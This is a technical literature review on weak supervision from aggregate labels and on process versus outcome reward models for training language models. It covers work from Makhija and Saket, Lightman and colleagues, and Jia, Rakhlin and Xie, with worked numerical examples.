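When each example has its own label, a technique called boosting combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. In each round, it gives more weight to the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. In *Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels*, Makhija and Saket (2024) proved that boosting can fail when each label covers a group of examples, even if every group has only two.

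When labels cover groups of sentences, boosting cannot always turn weak classifiers into a strong one. Suppose there are three sentences, and each pair is labeled as having exactly one true sentence. No assignment of true and false satisfies all three pairs, because two of the sentences must share a label. Yet however boosting weights the pairs, some assignment satisfies the two heaviest, which carry at least two thirds of the total weight. Boosting can therefore always find a classifier that is right about two of the three pairs, but never one that does better. Makhija and Saket built larger cases in which weak classifiers reach any chosen accuracy from 50% up to just below 100%, and no better classifier exists.

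The labels in these cases contradict each other, so a judge who always applied the rule correctly could not have produced them. The result shows a risk that arises when judges make mistakes, as people do.

Makhija and Saket also got round the problem for proportions by merging small bags into large ones and adding up the labels. A classifier that gets many small bags wrong will rarely get a merged bag exactly right, because the errors would have to cancel. So even modest accuracy on merged bags implies high accuracy on small ones. In one test with artificial data, they merged up to ten bags of five instances each. A simple classifier matched the totals of 72% of the merged bags and 93% of the small bags, and it labelled 98% of single instances correctly. Whether a similar method works for labels that depend on the best or worst instance is an open question.

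### Dividing the reward model's score among tokens

A chatbot's reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and gives each complete answer one score. Several methods divide that score among the tokens without collecting new judgements.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides the score in proportion to the reward model's attention to each token. Unlike RUDDER and most other redistribution methods, this method needs no second network. It also keeps the best policy the same. But like Hindsight PRIOR, it can give a large positive reward to a bad part of a good answer, such as a false claim that received a lot of attention.

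*RED* (2024) instead rewards each token with the change it makes to the reward model's score, which applies RUDDER's idea to an existing reward model. A harmful token can therefore lose points even in a good answer. However, the reward model learned from finished answers, so its score for half a sentence may mean little.

A token may be too small a unit to reward, since a word like "not" is neither good nor bad until the sentence is complete. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) give rewards to short stretches of text that are complete in meaning. Their reward model still learns from preferences between whole answers. They describe the resulting chatbot as competitive on three standard benchmarks. This is evidence that segment rewards can train a good chatbot, but it doesn't show that each segment's reward is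 right.

### Final answers and single steps in mathematics

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so labeling whole solutions takes almost no effort. Researchers call training on these labels outcome supervision. In process supervision, someone labels every step. Formally, the two differ only in how finely they divide the solution. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an outcome reward model is a process reward model with a single step.

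A correct final answer does not guarantee correct steps, because two mistakes can cancel out. The minimum rule then fails, because a solution with wrong steps gets a good label. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome supervision with process supervision on school mathematics. Both led to similar numbers of correct final answers, but process supervision led to fewer faulty steps.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels had a clearer advantage on harder problems. They trained two versions of a verifier, a model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. One version learned from automatic checks of final answers, and the other learned from people's judgements of every step. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from step labels at about 8%. These labels became PRM800K, the dataset used in the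 FRACTAL experiments.

### Step rewards without step labels

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so researchers later tried to get step rewards from final answers. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists more than six such methods.

*FreePRM* (2025) uses the crudest rule, labeling every step of a correct solution as correct and every step of a wrong solution as wrong. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 8, the first seven steps are labeled wrong even though they are correct. To limit the effect of such mislabeling, the model can assign some probability to a third option, besides correct and wrong, in doubtful cases.

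*AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. If its estimates after each of four steps are 0.8, 0.82, 0.3 and 0.25, the drop at step 3 marks that step as the first error. A second round of training uses these marks as step labels.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gets step rewards from the form of the outcome reward model. It defines the reward for a solution y as

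r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β is a positive constant. Training adjusts π until correct solutions get high rewards and wrong ones low rewards. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so every step has its own reward, and the step rewards add up to r(y) exactly. Suppose β = 1 and a solution has two steps. The trained model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.1, while the reference model gives 0.25 and 0.4. The rewards are log 2 = 0.69 and log ¼ = −1.39, which suggests that the second step is the bad one.

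On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method beat a strong alternative that estimated step labels by simulating many continuations, and it used less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding such step labels brought no further improvement, but a program generated them, so careful human labels might still help.

Makhija and colleagues acknowledge that FRACTAL may do worse than this method in mathematics, because FRACTAL scores each step without regard to the steps before it.

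### When final answers are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome labels need not be much less informative than step labels. Their method is the familiar one of fitting step rewards to totals by least squares and then training on the fitted rewards. For any policy, the gap between its true average return and the return that the fitted rewards predict is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

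H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R| / δ) / N )

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of labelled trajectories, and |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state to how often the pair appears in the data.

Earlier analyses compared whole trajectories, which can give a much larger ratio. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, and both appear equally often in the data. A policy that always takes the first option takes it twice as often as it appears in the data, so C = 2. But the trajectory made up of 20 first options is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as common under the policy as in the data.

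The theorem requires the label to be the exact sum of Markovian step rewards, the true reward function to be among those the learner considers, and the data to cover whatever the new policy does. The extension to preferences requires people to choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

For language models, the coverage condition is harder to meet than the example suggests. If the state is all the text so far, two solutions that differ in their first word never reach the same state. The ratio for the last step then equals the ratio for the whole solution, so C can still be a million. Methods with step labels usually rely on the same kind of coverage, so the comparison between the two kinds of label still holds, but both guarantees are weak for a model that starts to write in new ways.

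Under the theorem's bound, solutions with ten times as many steps may need 1,000 times as many labels for the same accuracy. The theorem also concerns the average return of a policy, not the reward for each step. Fitted rewards that match every total may still penalize the wrong step, so they may not help someone find the error in a proof.

Jia and colleagues also examined which step rewards are safe to use when a program can estimate the chance of success from any point. Consider two solutions that both start with a chance of 0.5:

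| | Chance of success after each step | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Correct solution | 0.3, 0.4, 1 | 1.7 | +0.5 |

Rewarding each step by the chance of success favours the wrong solution, because it looked promising for longer, while rewarding the change in that chance favours the correct one. Jia and colleagues proved more generally that a step's improvement over a policy's average behaviour is always a valid step reward, whichever policy one uses to measure it, but that using the chance of success as the reward can lead to a worse policy. This supports methods such as AutoPSV that look for drops in confidence, provided that their estimates are accurate.

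### Step labels in 2026

The 2023 experiment still influences how people build systems. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites it to support a checker that verifies intermediate arithmetic and where citations come from, as well as the final answer. The checker runs while the system is answering and doesn't train on step labels, so it adds no new evidence about how useful those labels are in training.

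*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses theoretically how much a verifier gains from labels on each step when the number of examples is fixed. Its running example is an assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Fixing the number of examples favours step labels, because each example then has 12 labels instead of one. If every label cost the same, a company that could afford 1,200 labels could check every step in 100 cases or only the verdict in 1,200.
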